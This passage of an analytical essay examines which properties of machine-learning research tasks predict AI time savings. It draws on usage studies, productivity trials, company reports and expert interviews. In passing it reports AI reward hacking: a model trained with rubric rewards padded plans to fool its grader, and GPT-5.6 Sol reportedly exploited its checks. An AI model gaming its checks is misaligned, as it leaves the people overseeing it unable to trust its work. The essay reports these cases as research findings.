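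Raters might also disagree about the E0 labels. A model can draft a plausible plan for next quarter in a minute, so a rater who thinks of the work as writing the plan could choose E1. This may be why chief executives score high on the rubric by Eloundou and colleagues and low on reinforcement learning. The order of the six index scores fits the pattern in earlier sections, but anyone who fills in such a table today already knows how AI has done on these tasks, so the fit is weak evidence for the rubric.

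### What researchers use Claude for

Usage records provide a check on a rubric that doesn't depend on a rater's opinion of AI. Agarwal, Agarwal and Rana (2025), in *What Work is AI Actually Doing?*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro score O\*NET tasks on 35 parameters and compared the scores with data from four million Claude conversations. Tasks that required creativity, complex thought and little routine work attracted the most use, which is roughly the reverse of what the 2018 rubric would predict. But 5% of tasks accounted for 59% of the conversations. Use was also measured as each task's share of all conversations, so a task can rank high because many Claude users have it in their jobs.

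Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (November 2026) partly corrects for this by comparing use with the time researchers spend on each kind of task. It covers 207,049 research sessions on individual plans between August 2 and September 30, including 78,135 in Claude Code. A language model matched each session to a task in *SciNet*, a database of scientific work generated with language models and modeled on O\*NET. The figures for researchers' time are also estimates from SciNet, and they exclude teaching, peer review and other non-research work.

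| Kind of task | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideation and hypothesis generation | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Data analysis's share of Claude sessions is about 1.2 times its share of time spent, and its share of Claude Code sessions is about 1.7 times its share of time spent. For ideation, the ratios are about 0.6 and 0.3. The pattern resembles the one in ML work.

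Anthropic also had a language model score how well AI could in theory do each task. Tasks in the top fifth made up about twice as large a share of Claude use as of research time, and about four times as large a share of Claude Code use, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), adds that researchers hardly used Claude for tasks in the bottom fifth, which includes most of the physical ones.

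A rubric scored by a language model can pick out the tasks on which scientists use AI most, but it is less clear whether the rubric would do so within ML work. Physical tasks probably account for much of the contrast between the top and bottom fifths, as they did for the correlation between the two exposure rubrics. The judge's training data may also include a lot of text about what people use AI for, in which case its ratings would match the sessions partly because they already reflect that use.

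The classifier that sorted the sessions also made mistakes. On 5,000 invented transcripts with known answers, it chose the right field 83% of the time but the right task only 69%. Such mistakes more often shrink a difference between groups than create one, unless the classifier tends to favor tasks that AI does well. Anthropic's correlations changed by no more than 0.04 when it kept only sessions the classifier was confident about.

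People working on AI and machine learning make up 1.2% of the world's researchers but account for 5.0% of the Claude sessions and 15.2% of the Claude Code sessions in this data. However, the figures by task combine all the sciences, and a chemist's data gathering has little in common with downloading a dataset for machine learning. The sample also excludes company plans, so it probably misses most of the work at leading AI laboratories.

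The low figure for ideation may have causes other than weak AI. Anthropic suggests that scientists may develop ideas in sessions the classifier labeled as something else, prefer to do this part themselves, or consider current AI limited at it. In a survey of 528 scientists, mostly active AI users in life and health sciences, ideation ranked first in importance to research results. In a separate sample from Claude Science, a product made for researchers, ideation accounted for 8% of sessions, slightly more than its share of research time.

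Usage data from OpenAI also suggest that AI has some influence on scientists' ideas. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. When exploring directions, the scientists often asked the AI to propose what to investigate. Once working on a specific research question, they typically supplied the idea themselves and asked for help refining or evaluating it.

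### Use and time saved

None of these figures measures speedup, and a task with more AI sessions can have a smaller speedup. Suppose a researcher has two tasks that would each take ten hours a week without AI. On the first she opens 20 sessions that save her three minutes each, for a speedup of 1.1x. On the second she opens two sessions that save her three hours each, for a speedup of 2.5x. Better agents could make session counts more misleading, because a task that once took ten rounds of correction may take a single session once the agent gets it right.

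People also use AI on tasks where it slows them down, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did. A usage study of them would have found strong demand.

Low use is just as hard to interpret. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) treats O\*NET tasks missing from an earlier Anthropic dataset as work people do by hand, which is reasonable for describing the present. But their absence doesn't show that AI would be slow at them, since people may not have tried AI on them or may not trust the result.

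How often people follow up on the AI's output is somewhat closer to a measure of time. Liao and colleagues found that scientists followed up on about a third of their requests to ask for clarification, checks or revisions. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often when a request required more scientific expertise. If every follow-up meant a failed attempt, p in the delegation formula would be about 0.67 and an average request would take 1.5 attempts. This estimate is too pessimistic because some follow-ups only asked for an explanation, but it also leaves out any time scientists spent checking without sending a message.

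Anthropic's study uses an economic model to estimate how much faster research could go. In the model, research output in statistics and computer science would roughly double with current AI capabilities, and would rise by at most 15 to 16 times if AI did every step that isn't physical. Anthropic presents these as scenarios that depend on its assumptions. They aren't evidence that a capability score predicts speedup, because Anthropic did not time any researchers.

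A real test would score a set of ML tasks first and then time people doing them with and without AI. METR's 2025 trial already did the timing, on tasks that the developers had described in advance. Raters who didn't know the results could score those descriptions with both rubrics and check whether AI slowed down higher-scoring tasks less. With only 246 tasks and early-2025 tools, the comparison could detect only large differences. A new trial with current agents would need to stop developers from holding back tasks, as they did in METR's follow-up, because a good rubric would probably score those tasks highest.

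## Which observations do not fit the explanation?

If the five properties determine where AI saves time, AI should save the most time on checkable, well-documented coding and the least on ideas and open-ended judgment. Several findings from 2026 seem to contradict this, though some of the contradictions may come from how people measured the work.

### Faster ideas

The properties predict a small speedup for generating research ideas, because nobody can check an idea quickly and judging one takes experience. Scientists report a larger speedup. *Science at the Frontier*, OpenAI's study of academic scientists who use ChatGPT, included a survey of 251 scientists. According to UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas*, respondents estimated that without AI, research programming would take almost three times as long and generating ideas twice as long. These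 are presumably speedups in human attention. Programming gains more, as the properties predict. But respondents also said they finished research tasks in general nearly twice as fast, so generating ideas gains about as much as the average task.

However, "generating ideas" includes finding out what others have tried, listing possible variations and picking one. A model can do the first two quickly because they draw on material that published papers cover well, but the scientist still makes the choice. This would fit the study's message data, in which scientists with a specific question typically supplied the idea themselves.

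The estimates also do not measure the quality of the ideas. Elisabeth Bik, a research-integrity consultant, warned that using AI to look for ideas could concentrate research on popular topics. Coverage in training data would have this effect, because a model trained on published papers will tend to suggest what those papers already discuss.

According to UA.News, about 45% of the scientists lost some time verifying or fixing what ChatGPT told them, and anyone who forgot to subtract this time would have reported too large a speedup. Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT.. والنتائج مفاجئة* (2026) reports another objection from outside researchers, that participants chose to join the program and people interested in AI are more likely to do so. Even a true 2x speedup in ideation would speed up research as a whole by only 1.04x, because ideation takes about 7% of research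 time by the estimates in *SciNet*.

Evidence from OpenAI's staff is harder to dismiss because it concerns particular ideas that worked. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes what researchers told the company about two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 18, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers responsible for post-training (the stages after pretraining) and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

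These reports are a few people's recollections, and it is hard to assign credit for an idea that came out of a conversation. Improving an idea that someone is already testing is also closer to experiment design than to choosing a direction. Still, the reports are evidence against a strict version of the explanation, in which AI contributes nothing to ideas until it has good research taste.

### Larger savings on longer tasks

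Anthropic found that AI saves proportionally more time on tasks that take people longer, even though these tasks tend to need more context and judgment. For its January Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude questions about anonymized records of its use in November 2025, including how long each task would take a person and whether Claude had succeeded. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* summarizes the result as larger time savings on complex tasks, but also more failures. When companies sent requests to Claude through their own software, it succeeded on about 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those over five hours.

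The delegation formula can produce this pattern. A fall in p from 0.60 to 0.45 raises the expected number of attempts from 1.7 to 2.2, so the person checks about a third more attempts, while the job she avoids doing by hand is at least five times as long. The result depends on how quickly explaining and checking grow with the job, as these illustrative numbers show:

| | One-hour job | Five-hour job, three times the explaining and checking | Five-hour job, five times the explaining and checking |
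|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining (s) | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Checking one attempt (c) | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Chance of success (p) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Speedup in human attention | 2.8x | 3.7x | 2.2x |

If Anthropic's estimates are right, they are evidence against Liang's argument that human effort grows in proportion to task size, rather than against the five properties. But Claude estimated the times from transcripts, which don't show how long users spent testing the results afterward. Longer tasks probably need more testing, so the estimates may exaggerate the savings most for those tasks, where the savings look largest.

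Users also affect the success rates. In API use, where programs send the requests, Claude's success rate fell to 50% on tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, where people chat with the model, Anthropic estimated that the rate would fall to 50% at about 19 hours. Anthropic attributes the gap to users correcting Claude as they go. Correcting Claude takes attention, so the 19-hour estimate partly depends on users' persistence.

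AI also speeds up whole jobs less than it speeds up individual tasks. Anthropic had estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points to annual growth in US labor productivity. Accounting for failed tasks lowered the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2, and accounting for essential tasks that AI can't speed up lowered it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

### Much more code but few more releases

The same kind of loss shows up in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many people who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. The study covers autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone.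 With all three, output rose by very different amounts along the way from code to product:

| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

These are ratios of output, not speedups on fixed tasks. If easy checking sped up software work as a whole, releases should have risen much more. The table is consistent with the explanation if the properties predict speedups on single tasks and the remaining human tasks limit overall output. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and the human effort at the next. With this value in the formula for a company's pace of progress, equal weights and no extra human effort, even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output to only about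 1.26 times its original level.

The gap between a 180% rise in commits and a 30% rise in releases is also somewhat overstated, because the 180% includes agents that work alone. These agents can't release software directly, so the researchers didn't calculate their effect on releases, as Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity*. Without these agents, commits rose 140%, which is the better figure to compare with the 30%.

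The results from app stores fit the explanation less well. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. A larger share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The researchers can't tell whether the extra apps are worse or users take time to find them.

A test suite can confirm that an app does what its developer specified, but it can't show whether anyone wants the app. How easily someone can check a task is therefore weak evidence of whether the task was worth doing. The study excludes companies' internal software, which is most of what AI laboratories write, so it supports this conclusion for ML work only by analogy.

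### Short horizons on real research tasks

In September, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that agents were doing much worse on real research than benchmarks suggested. Using OpenAI's internal data, he estimated that its agents had an 80% time horizon of about 15 minutes from January to July, counting only tasks they finished without human help. The estimate for July alone was similar. By contrast, METR estimated an 80% horizon of three hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and Naam extrapolated about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol from its benchmark scores.

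The properties predict such a gap, because benchmark tasks come with complete instructions and automatic checks, while a researcher's request may depend on last week's conversation. Naam similarly argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks because tasks must be scored mechanically. The lack of progress is harder to explain, since some of OpenAI's research tasks are also easy to check and should have benefited from better models.

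Later data have made that part of the argument out of date. OpenAI reported in November that, from March to October, agents' unassisted success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In an update the same month, Naam accepted that the 80% horizon grew between June and October, but much more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts had predicted. He estimates the horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes at Google.

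An 80% horizon can stay almost the same while success on longer tasks doubles. In the September data, agents already completed 86% of tasks shorter than 15 minutes. If many of the remaining failures came from vague requests or broken tools, a better model would fix few of them. On a four-hour task, the model's ability probably matters more.

The gap also depends on the success threshold. Naam calculates that benchmark-based estimates of the 80% horizon are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure. The gap looks much smaller at 50%. Agents succeeded on 46% of tasks of two to four hours, so they probably reach 50% at roughly two hours. METR's usual method gave an estimate of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is five to six times as long, though OpenAI's researchers also had newer models by October. Some of the gap may come from different ways of measuring time, because METR's horizons use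 the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert in the field might need as little as a tenth of that.

The gap between benchmark tasks and real research tasks fits the explanation, but it doesn't show which property causes the gap, because the two kinds of task differ in context, verifiability and familiarity at once.

### Better at reports than at inference code

OpenAI's November figures for different kinds of work are a more serious problem for the account. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* add several rates to the ones in OpenAI's summary. The table combines two breakdowns, one by specific task and one by broad category, so some rows may overlap:

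| Kind of work | Success without human help | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | OpenAI |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | iXBT |
| Communication | 69% | TechRadar |
| Analysis | 58% | TechRadar |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% | TechRadar |
| Launching training runs | 35% | OpenAI |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% | iXBT |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% | OpenAI |

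Monitoring fits the explanation well because a crashed run is easy to recognize, but inference code, which runs a finished model for its users, does not. A program can check the code's output and measure its speed, much as it can for a kernel. Verifiability alone would therefore put inference code near the top for AI speedup and written reports near the bottom.

Other properties could explain part of the reversal. A company's serving system is large and private, and some faults appear only when many people use it at once, so the agent may lack context and quick feedback. Inference tasks may also be longer than requests for a short summary, and agents succeed less often on longer tasks.

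The way OpenAI judges success may also favor work that is hard to check, because a report with a wrong conclusion may look finished, while failing code produces an error message. Suppose agents truly succeeded on 43% of both infrastructure and communication tasks, and the classifier caught every failure in the code but missed 46% of the failures in the reports. Communication would then appear to have a 69% success rate, which is the published figure. OpenAI's researchers find that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take substantial correction, according to TechRadar.

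Poor verifiability can both lower the true speedup and raise the measured success rate. This would make the five properties look less predictive than they are, but it could also be used to explain away any result that contradicts the account. People would have to check a sample of the reports by hand to find out which explanation is right.

### Delegation choices and people's own estimates

Success rates can also rise because people give AI easier tasks. Suppose agents succeed on 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones and never improve. If the share of easy tasks among those researchers delegate rises from 5% to 43%, the overall success rate rises from 23% to 46%, matching OpenAI's March and October figures for tasks of two to four hours. A shift that large seems unlikely among tasks of similar length, so the agents probably did improve. But OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate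 may account for some of the gain.

Delegation choices can also hide progress. If 80% of delegated tasks are easy, the same agents succeed on 68% overall. Suppose better agents succeed on 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and researchers respond by delegating more hard tasks, so that only 45% of delegated tasks are easy. The overall success rate is still 68%.

People's estimates of their own gains are just as hard to interpret, because they depend on how the question is asked. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If the remaining 60% with agents would produce as much as the full team without them, each person's gain is 1/0.6, or about 1.7x. Anthropic's staff estimated a gain of 4x in one poll, and users of its best internal model estimated 12x in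 others. The companies and models differ, but probably not enough to explain a sevenfold range.

The properties tend to occur together, so a finding that AI helps most with familiar, well-specified and easily tested code also doesn't show which of them predicts the speedup.

### A trial that varies one property at a time

A better test would start with pairs of ML tasks that differ in one property and are otherwise the same:

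| Property | Version that should favor AI | Version that should not |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Rewrite a data loader, with a test suite | The same rewrite, without the tests |
| Feedback latency | Tune a small model and see each score at once | The same tuning, with each score held back for five hours |
| Self-contained context | Fix a bug, with notes on the team's conventions | The same fix, without the notes |
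| Coverage in training data | Write a routine with PyTorch | Write it with a private library that has the same functions |
| Tacit judgment | Decide which runs to stop, using written criteria | The same decision, without the criteria |

The last pair is the weakest, because researchers can't write down tacit judgment. The others are practical, and raters who don't know the results could check beforehand that each pair differs only in the intended way.

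A coin flip would then decide whether a participant may use AI on each task, and nobody would do both versions of the same task. The trial should also time people without AI, because a test suite or a set of notes helps them too. If tests cut the time from 80 minutes to 60 without AI and from 60 to 20 with it, they raise AI's speedup from 1.3x to 3x. The trial should record attention and elapsed time separately, since held-back scores should mainly affect elapsed time. People who don't know whether a participant used AI should grade the results, which would avoid having models grade models.

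Such a trial would have to be fairly large. If times varied as much as in METR's 2025 trial, using the same 246 tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting a property's effect only if the property changed the speedup by a factor of about 1.6. Detecting a factor of 1.2 would take about 1,450 tasks. Researchers could need fewer tasks by varying several properties independently on the same tasks, for example by also providing the notes on conventions for half of the tasks that have test suites.

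Companies have run randomized trials with far more people. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer et al., 2025) combined three experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, with 4,867 developers in total. Each company gave a random subset of its developers an AI tool that suggests code. Developers with access completed 26% more tasks (95% confidence interval about 6% to 46%). The experiments measured the average effect of access, so they can't show which properties of a task matter, but they show that companies can randomize AI tools during ordinary work.

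Finding people willing to work without AI would be harder today, as METR found in its follow-up trial. According to Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers in an OpenAI poll preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. A company could instead give half the participants the newest model and the other half an older one, as METR did in its pilot with a fixed task. This would show which properties determine the gain from better models, but not the speedup over working without AI.

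A few measures that people have already proposed come close to this test. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests metrics that AI companies could track and ranks them roughly by effort. Randomized trials that compare people and AI come closest, but take significantly more effort than staff surveys or benchmark tests. Records of how researchers spend their time are easier to collect, and Chan and colleagues suggest that outside groups could build the time-tracking software. If a company matched those records to property scores for the tasks on Epoch AI's list, it could see whether hours fall fastest on the tasks that the properties predict. Researchers would still choose which tasks to delegate, but the company would no longer depend on their memory of how long tasks took.

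## Which of the obstacles are temporary and which will last?

A trial could show which properties matter for today's agents, but some of those may stop mattering as agents improve. One way to sort the obstacles is to ask whether each would remain for an AI system as able as the best researcher, with the same access to people, records and computers. Obstacles that would remain are durable, and the rest are contingent, because better tools, data or models would remove them.

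### What would still slow down an excellent researcher

Missing context and missing tools can be fixed. Even an outstanding researcher would do badly if her team kept her out of its chat threads, experiment logs and computers. With access, she would learn within weeks why the team had dropped last year's experiments. Agents also lack her memory. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), point out that current systems can use only what their training or the task supplies, and don't build up skills over time as people do. This is a serious weakness of today's systems, but it isn't inherent in the work.

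Thin coverage in training data is also contingent, since a good engineer can learn a private library from its code and a few examples. The other properties are mixed:

| Property | What better AI with full access would remove | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained context | Searching for conventions, reasons and past results | Choices that nobody has made yet |
| Coverage in training data | Unfamiliarity with private code and new methods | Very little |
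| Feedback latency | Idle time, bugs and badly chosen experiments | The hours that a necessary run takes |
| Verifiability | Rechecking work that a trusted colleague would get right | Noise between runs, and doubt about untried ideas |
| Tacit judgment | Disputed, because it depends on whether training can produce taste | Differences over what is worth wanting |

The need to wait for computation will only partly go away. A better researcher needs fewer runs, but if she needs a six-hour run, she still has to wait for it. How much this slows a whole company depends on whether labor can replace computing power, which is still disputed.

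Some of the uncertainty will also last. In the duplicate-page project, scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 points between seeds, so even someone who knew the filter's true effect couldn't predict a single run's score much more precisely than that. Nobody can be sure that an untried idea will work, though some people guess better than others. Language models already predict part of the variation in experimental results, and no one knows how much of the rest is predictable.

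Somebody also has to decide what the goal is and take responsibility for that decision. If the filter raises the benchmark score but makes arithmetic worse, an excellent AI system could explain the trade-off and recommend a choice. The company would still have to decide whether to accept the recommendation, and answer for it if customers complained. This obstacle will probably last, but the decisions may not take much time.

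The delegation formula shows how much of a slowdown could be temporary. Judging whether the filter's small gain was real took 240 minutes by hand and even longer with an agent, mostly because the researcher had to check the agent's work. Suppose an AI system already knew the project's history and she trusted its verdicts as much as a senior colleague's. With 10 minutes of explaining, 15 minutes of checking and a success rate of 0.9, she would spend about 27 minutes, a 9x speedup in human attention. The 16 extra training runs would still need 96 machine-hours, or two days if she could run two at a time.

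The short checking time in this example depends on the researcher trusting the system, and ability alone doesn't justify that trust. A researcher who knows that a system sometimes exploits its checks, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol, has reason to go through its evidence again, however able it is.

### What researchers expected in 2024

In 2024, Owen interviewed eight researchers for Epoch AI about what they expected over the next five years. All eight expected AI to take over implementation, such as coding and debugging, before it took over creating hypotheses or analyzing results. They disagreed much more about how quickly this would happen. Two expected agents that could implement experiments from a plain-language description, four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected only modest effects.

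A little over two years later, the predicted order has held up better than the predicted pace:

| Prediction in 2024 | Who made it | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation before hypotheses and analysis | All eight | Mostly held |
| Bugs with clear error messages are easier than silently wrong results | Three | Held |
| Mainly assistance, with little full automation, until 2029 | Six | Overtaken at the leading companies |
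| Agents that implement experiments from a description by 2029 | Two | Partly true already |
| A gain of 20% to 50% at the very most | One | Held for code suggestions, overtaken for agents |
| Companies might use spare computing power for experiments instead of agents | Three | Doubtful, since OpenAI now uses far more of it to run coding models |

The first row is less certain than the others because OpenAI's agents succeed without help more often on analysis than on building research infrastructure. However, that difference may come from how OpenAI judges success.

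The six researchers who expected mainly assistance underestimated how soon agents would work alone. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an AI system that worked for 19 days without human intervention on one of the largest tasks in the MirrorCode coding benchmark, at a cost of $2,600. But the best model solves only 56% of the benchmark, and OpenAI's agents complete only about a third of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help. The two optimists were right about the direction, but agents can't yet implement every experiment a researcher describes.

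The researcher who set a ceiling of 20% to 50% was talking about tools that assist a programmer. That was a good estimate for such tools, since code suggestions raised completed tasks by 26% in trials at three companies. The researcher also told Owen that the real question was when AI would substitute for labor instead of complementing it. The forecast failed because companies moved from suggestions to agents, which do more of the task themselves.

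The interviewees also disagreed about how researchers spend their time. Owen asked what would change if an agent could carry out well-defined experiments by itself. One participant said it would automate 60% of their work, while another thought it would save hours or days in a project of several months, and both could have been right about their own work. By Amdahl's law, automating 60% of the work caps the speedup at 2.5x, and saving five days in a 60-day project caps it at about 1.09x.

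The more skeptical participant also thought that researchers need to write new code themselves, because the decisions they make while writing it help them work out later what went wrong. Even with a system as able as the best researcher, this obstacle would remain unless people let the system interpret the results too, much as a senior researcher relies on a good student.

Participants also named weaknesses that limit AI. Four named reliability and four named open-ended planning, and two in each group expected substantial improvement within five years. Two named deep reasoning and two named novelty, and none of them expected substantial improvement. GPT-6 Astra's results on unpublished and unsolved mathematics problems suggest that the participants who named reasoning were too pessimistic, at least where a program can check the answer.

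### Will models acquire taste?

The argument that research taste is a temporary obstacle comes mainly from Anthropic, which suggests that taste may be "just another AI capability" that models lack for a time and then acquire, as they did with explaining why a joke is funny, working out what other people believe, and solving linguistic riddles. People once thought these skills were distinctively human, and nobody wrote down rules for them. Newer models also did clearly better than older ones in Anthropic's test of choosing the next step in an investigation. The company says that every capability it can measure, including less tangible ones such as code quality, has followed the same upward curve.

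The comparison with jokes has a weakness. A person can tell within seconds whether an explanation of a joke is right, and the internet contains many jokes and explanations of them. It can take months to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing, and researchers learn this only about the directions they chose. Anthropic's claim about its curves also applies only to what the company can measure, which leaves out most of the judgment in dispute.

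Anthropic concedes that the trend could stall. More computing power and data might not give models the judgment that separates a competent researcher from a great one, in which case progress would need a new idea, such as a replacement for the transformer. Shortages of chips or electricity could also stop progress first. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely and argues that it would matter less than it seems, because most progress is incremental. That argument supports the idea that research can speed up without such judgment, but it gives no reason to expect that models will acquire it.

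Skeptics believe that judgment will lag because the tasks AI has taken over so far are unusual. Toner and colleagues describe the view that these tasks are easier than most to delimit, describe and assess. If so, improvement on them is weak evidence that AI will improve on other tasks, and faster progress only brings researchers to the next obstacle sooner. A PhD student told Field and colleagues that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while ML models tend to learn what is typical in their data. People with decades of experience also find it hard to spot the exceptional ideas.

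Asking what the best researcher could do doesn't resolve this disagreement. The best researchers developed their taste from perhaps a few dozen projects of their own and the work they saw around them, so an equally able system wouldn't need hundreds of thousands of examples. In that sense, the shortage of training signal is a limit of today's AI. But the question assumes that somebody can build such a system, which is what the two sides disagree about. It separates obstacles in the work from limits of today's AI, but it doesn't predict when, or whether, those limits will go away.

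### How far experts disagree

Field and colleagues interviewed the 25 researchers before some of the largest gains in coding. Seventeen described the same path, in which AI gets good at programming, becomes more autonomous and eventually does research. One researcher at a leading AI company expected that a model that is really good at coding would already be almost good enough at ML research. The two conference papers that reviewers rejected in 2026 are evidence against this, because the agents had completed all the engineering.

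Fifteen of the 25 separated having ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them located the difficulty in telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce ideas in large numbers. Sixteen interviews mentioned some constraint on progress. Computing power came up in eleven and data in five:

| View | Interviews (of 25) |
|---|---|
| AI progresses from coding to research | 17 |
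| Having ideas and carrying them out are different abilities | 15 |
| Computing power could limit progress | 11 |
| Data could limit progress | 5 |
| The hard part of ideas is validating them | 2 |

These are counts of people who raised a point, so someone who never mentioned computing power may still think it matters. Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers have seen recent progress more closely, but people who believe in it are also more likely to join these companies, which have investors to impress. Academics have the opposite bias if, as one professor said, their culture treats criticism as a sign of knowledge. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and didn't choose them at random, so the split may differ among AI researchers as a whole.

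Some participants held both views. The PhD student who doubted that current models could produce a groundbreaking idea also expected AI to find much more efficient ways of pretraining within one or two years. In OpenAI's November reports, some pretraining researchers credited Codex with useful ideas, which is a partial step toward such improvements.

CSET held its workshop in July 2025, with participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner and colleagues don't say how many people held each view. Those with strong opinions formed two groups, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced AI and the other expecting slower progress that levels off while people are still better at some key tasks. The report describes four ways that automation could unfold, which differ in what happens to the obstacles:

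| Model | What happens to the obstacles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI overcomes them one after another | The productivity boost grows from perhaps 20% to 10x, 100x and 1,000x |
| Fizzle | AI does more of the work, but the gains are too small to drive further gains | Capabilities level off fairly early |
| Amdahl's law | Some tasks resist automation | Progress stays manageable and people remain closely involved |
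| Expanding pie | New obstacles appear as AI overcomes old ones | Progress may be fast, but people remain central |

If new work for people keeps appearing as AI automates the old (the "expanding pie"), a list of today's obstacles may miss the ones that matter in five years. Some new obstacles have already appeared, such as reviewing large amounts of AI-written code and building evaluations that agents can't cheat. Both seem to depend on current circumstances, so they don't show that new work for people will keep appearing.

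Toner and colleagues doubt that new evidence will settle the matter, since each group can explain away the other's evidence. For example, models at the time of the workshop had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. One side could take this as a sign of limited intelligence, and the other as a problem with the software around the models.

They still recommend tracking AI's progress through four kinds of work, in order: engineering, conducting experiments, having ideas, and setting strategy. The time AI takes to move from each to the next would give some evidence about how long the last will take. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the last two. *TasteVal* and *IdeaTaste* now cover parts of the third, but choosing a whole research program is still hard to test. A company could also report how much of its experimental computing goes to AI-designed experiments, which would show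 how far its managers trust AI's taste with scarce resources.

### Turning an unclear check into a usable one

Part of the dispute about taste is whether researchers can create a training signal where none exists. One approach is to break a vague question, such as whether a research plan is any good, into specific ones. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) did this with published papers in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. A language model read each paper and wrote down its research goal and ten requirements that a good plan should meet. For a project on improving the documentation that AI systems read before using software tools, the requirements included covering a wide range of situations and having a way to decide when to stop revising.

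Goel and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 6,872 such goals from ML papers. The model had to write a plan of at most 750 words without access to the requirements. A frozen copy of the original model, which had access to them, graded the plan. A requirement counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan also followed general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws. The reward was the share of requirements met, with a penalty for exceeding the length limit.

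This saves experts a lot of time. In a later test, experts had 45 minutes to compare two plans. The training method has the model write eight plans for each goal, so grading them by hand at that rate would take about 20,600 hours for one pass through the data, or roughly ten years of full-time work.

In that test, 25 ML experts compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 research goals, with three experts on each:

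| Question | Trained model's plan preferred |
|---|---|
| More useful overall | 70.0% |
| Better at meeting the requirements | 77.1% |
| More thorough and robust | 72.5% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible, with less needless complexity | 36.4% |

The experts also rated 84% of the requirements as necessary for a good plan, so a model can extract a reasonable checklist from a paper. But the average score rose only from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10, and the plans became harder to carry out. Nobody ran the plans, so the 73.4% is a prediction about results.

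A model can also learn to raise its rubric score without improving its work. After about 120 training steps, the grader's scores kept rising, but scores from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, stopped improving on some guidelines. The plans had begun to include superfluous details that may have fooled the grader, so Goel and colleagues chose an earlier version of the model. They could detect the problem because a stronger model existed, but a company training its best model wouldn't have a stronger one and would need people to check. Three leading models agreed only weakly with the experts when judging the same pairs of plans (a kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

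These rubrics make experiment design easier to check, but they don't help with choosing a direction, because people supply the goal. Learned judges, models trained to predict how well something will turn out, could help with that choice. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained one on 720,341 pairs of papers, each pair matched by field and period. The judge learned to identify from the titles and abstracts which paper had gained significantly more citations.

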